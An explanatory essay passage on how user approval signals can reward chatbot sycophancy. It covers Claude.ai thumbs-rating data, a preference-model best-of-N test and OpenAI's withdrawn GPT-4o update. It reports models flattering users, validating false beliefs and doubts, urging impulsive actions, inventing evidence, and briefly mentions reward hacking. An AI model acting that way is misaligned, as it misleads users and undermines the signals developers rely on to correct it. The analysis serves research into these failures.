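Believing a response probably influences users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings more than crowd workers' comparisons. Someone who asks a chatbot whether knuckle cracking causes arthritis may not know the answer, and usually sees only one response. A crowd worker sees two responses, which may contradict each other, and may have been told to look up the facts.

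The signals that don't depend on people also have weaknesses. An AI judge can accept a bad argument, as the AI juror did when prosecutor models invented evidence. An automatic check covers only what its designer thought to include. Anthropic's review of the training data for Fable 5.1 has a section on reward hacking, which is when a model exploits a flaw in a check instead of doing the task. The reward signal would then fail without anyone approving the response or believing it.

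Companies rarely publish how they weight their reward signals, so outsiders can't tell how much approval matters overall. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra attributes part of the model's improved alignment to changes in "our grading during reinforcement learning", but doesn't describe the changes.

### What Claude.ai users approved of

The most extensive evidence about users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings comes from *Who's in Charge?*. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations on Claude.ai that could distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In a severe case involving beliefs, the AI confirms a delusion or supplies invented information. A user's value judgements are at risk if they rely on the AI to tell them whether they are a good person, and their actions are at risk if they let it make personal decisions for them. The paper calls these risks "disempowerment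 potential" because a transcript often can't show whether harm followed.

Claude Opus 4.5 rated each conversation as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential of each kind. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would fail only on those the human rated severe.

Severe cases were rare. Anthropic reports on 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025, of which about 1 in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to distort value judgements and 1 in 6,000 to distort actions.

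To study approval, the team used a separate set of 563,612 interactions that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Of these ratings, 79.8% were thumbs-up. The team compared this baseline with the thumbs-up rates for conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion and for conversations in which distortion seemed to have happened.

| Conversations | Thumbs-up rate compared with the baseline |
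|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions | Higher for all three |
| Signs that the user had adopted false beliefs | Higher |
| Signs that the user's value judgements had become distorted | Much lower |
| Signs that the user had taken actions at odds with their values | Much lower |

The row on distorted value judgements may be based on few conversations. The team found no such cases among the 1.5 million from December.

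### Approval before a mistake comes to light

The second row is the closest this data comes to directly linking adoption with approval. People who have just adopted a false belief can't tell that it is false, so they feel they have learned something. Some told Claude "you've opened my eyes". By contrast, many of the people whose actions had become distorted had already seen the results. They had sent a partner or relative a message Claude drafted, then wrote things like "I should have listened to my own intuition".

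This suggests that approval depends partly on when people give it. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, simulated customers likewise approved of false sales talk until they learned how their purchases had turned out. A Claude.ai user who finds out a week later that a claim was false may never go back to change their rating. A reward model trained on these ratings would then learn from the original thumbs-up but not from the user's later regret.

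However, the way the team identified these cases makes the contrast look stronger than it is. "You've opened my eyes" signals adoption but also expresses approval, and "I should have listened to my own intuition" is a complaint. Users will tend to click thumbs-up after writing the first and thumbs-down after writing the second, whatever the link between belief and approval. A better test would identify adoption without relying on praise or regret, for instance by asking users about the disputed claim before and after the conversation.

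The higher ratings in the first row needn't come from adoption either. In the December conversations, the most common way Claude risked distorting beliefs was validating what users already thought, and outright fabrication was rare. Most of these users were looking for validation. Many may have approved of Claude because it agreed with them, like the knuckle rater who picks the answer that matches their belief and stays at 70%.

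### What else could explain the ratings

A click also doesn't show which part of a conversation someone liked. Users click on a particular message, but Sharma and colleagues treat the rating as applying to the whole conversation, and the classification covers the turns before that message. A user could get bad advice early on, then a useful recipe, and click thumbs-up for the recipe.

The users who click are also self-selected. Suppose 60% of users are pleased with their conversation, whether it is about software or a relationship. If pleased and displeased users are equally likely to rate software conversations, 60% of those ratings will be positive. If pleased users are three times as likely as displeased ones to rate relationship conversations, 82% of those ratings will be positive, even though users are no happier with them. Sharma and colleagues found consistent patterns within subject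 areas, so a simple difference between subjects is unlikely to explain them. But pleased users could still be more likely to click after a validating conversation than after an ordinary one.

Timing may also have raised the thumbs-up rate for conversations with potential for distortion. These conversations became more common as the overall thumbs-up rate rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, so more of them come from months when ratings were higher in general. No month had a rate above 83.7%, so timing could put them at most about four points above the baseline.

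A similar problem affects the paper's analysis of popularity. In mental health and psychology, months when the subject made up more of the rated conversations also had higher rates of potential distortion, with a correlation of 0.92. In software development, the correlation was −0.92. But potential distortion became more common over the year while mental health's share of conversations grew and software's shrank. Those trends would produce correlations like these even if no user preferred distorting conversations. Sharma and colleagues caution that they can't separate such a preference from other causes.

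The most important limit of thumbs data for training is that users saw only one response to each message, so the data contain no comparisons between responses. A reward model needs such comparisons because it has to rank different responses to the same message. A user who gave a thumbs-up to "you're absolutely right" might have liked a careful reply even more.

### Choosing among 32 responses

The paper's second test compared responses to the same message. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations, each ending with a message that invited a distorting response, such as a request to confirm a conspiracy theory or to make a decision for the user. The test used the 360 conversations that most often drew distorting responses from a smaller model instructed to give them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 responses to each, and Opus 4.5 judged which ones supported distortion.

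The team used best-of-N sampling with a preference model, which is a reward model trained to predict preferences. The model was about the size of Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. As the number of candidates grew, the share of distorting responses among its top choices would rise if it scored them higher than other responses, and fall if it scored them lower. The share did not change substantially in either direction.

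If 30% of the responses support distortion, a preference model that is indifferent to distortion will choose one of them 30% of the time, however many candidates it has. If those responses score half a standard deviation higher on average, and scores follow a bell curve, the model will choose one about 54% of the time from 32 candidates. A model that always avoids distortion will almost never choose one. The flat result is therefore reasonable evidence against a strong preference in either direction.

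The preference model could still have favoured distortion on some prompts and disfavoured it on others. The paper prints four pairs of responses in which the model gave the distorting one the higher score. In one pair, a user with a report due at five o'clock hasn't eaten and asks the AI to "just decide for me". Both responses advise eating first and then returning to the report. The one that gives direct orders scored 0.838, while the one that ends by asking what sounds more doable scored −0.139. If these scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the model predicts that people would choose the orders about 73% of the time.

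Many people would call that the better response. The user asked for a decision and got one, and neither response makes a false claim the user might believe. The test combined cases like this with conspiracy theories and moral verdicts, so its overall result doesn't show how the preference model treats responses that would give someone a false belief.

Sharma and colleagues also found that the grader sometimes classified similar responses differently for no apparent reason, and sometimes classified identical advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best". Random errors of this kind would make a real preference harder to detect. The prompts were artificial and chosen to provoke distortion, so the results don't show how often distortion would occur in ordinary use.

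### Why a preference model may differ from users

Users gave conversations with potential for distortion more thumbs-up than average, while the preference model was roughly neutral about distorting responses. Both results can be right because they rest on different comparisons. The thumbs ratings come from different people having different conversations. If people who discuss their relationships rate generously, those conversations will score well whatever the AI writes. The preference model compared responses to the same message, so a user's general generosity would cancel out, just as a claim shared by two responses cancels out in the Bradley–Terry formula.

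Crowd workers may also judge replies differently from users. They rate replies to strangers, so they have less reason to reward validation. A developer can also tell crowd workers to value honesty, or add rankings by an AI judge, whereas users can rate a reply for any reason. Anthropic's emphasis on honesty and harmlessness may therefore have offset some of the appeal of validation.

Sharma and colleagues suggest a less reassuring reason why the preference model didn't penalise distortion. If the preferences it learned from record people's satisfaction in the moment, they may contain little information about what those people would think later. A preference model can improve on raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings by learning from better-informed judges, but more ratings of the same kind wouldn't add that information.

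### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a version of GPT-4o trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI, the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

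OpenAI had combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but its early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI also said that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable responses and had probably amplified the problem.

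Changes that each look harmless can do this together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the main reward signal scores the curt, correct answer about knuckles 0.6 points above the warm, wrong one. Adding a thumbs signal raises the warm answer's score by 0.35 points, and a second change raises it by another 0.35. Either change alone leaves the correct answer ahead by 0.25 points, but both together put the wrong answer ahead by 0.1, so training begins to favour it.

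User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI tried the new model on a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares versions by measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use them. The users seemed to like it. The results of OpenAI's other behavioural tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

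Using approval both to train and to test a model makes some mistakes hard to catch. If users like flattery, a thumbs signal can teach the model to flatter them, and they will then favour that model in the A/B test. OpenAI's account is good evidence that a model can win users' approval while its developer considers its behaviour worse. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs signal caused that behaviour, because OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't publish a comparison with the same update without that signal.

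In its first account, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Later feedback would still measure approval, but users would have had more time to discover mistakes. In its second account, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good, so it could reject a model that users like.

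Neither account reports what users believed before or after talking with the model. Someone whose doubts the model validated may have become surer of them, or may have enjoyed the sympathy without changing their mind. Others may have disbelieved the flattery and clicked thumbs-up because it amused them. The thumbs data would look the same in all these cases. An A/B test already assigns different versions of a model to separate groups, so OpenAI could have compared the versions' effects on belief by asking some users in each group what they believed about the subjects they had discussed.
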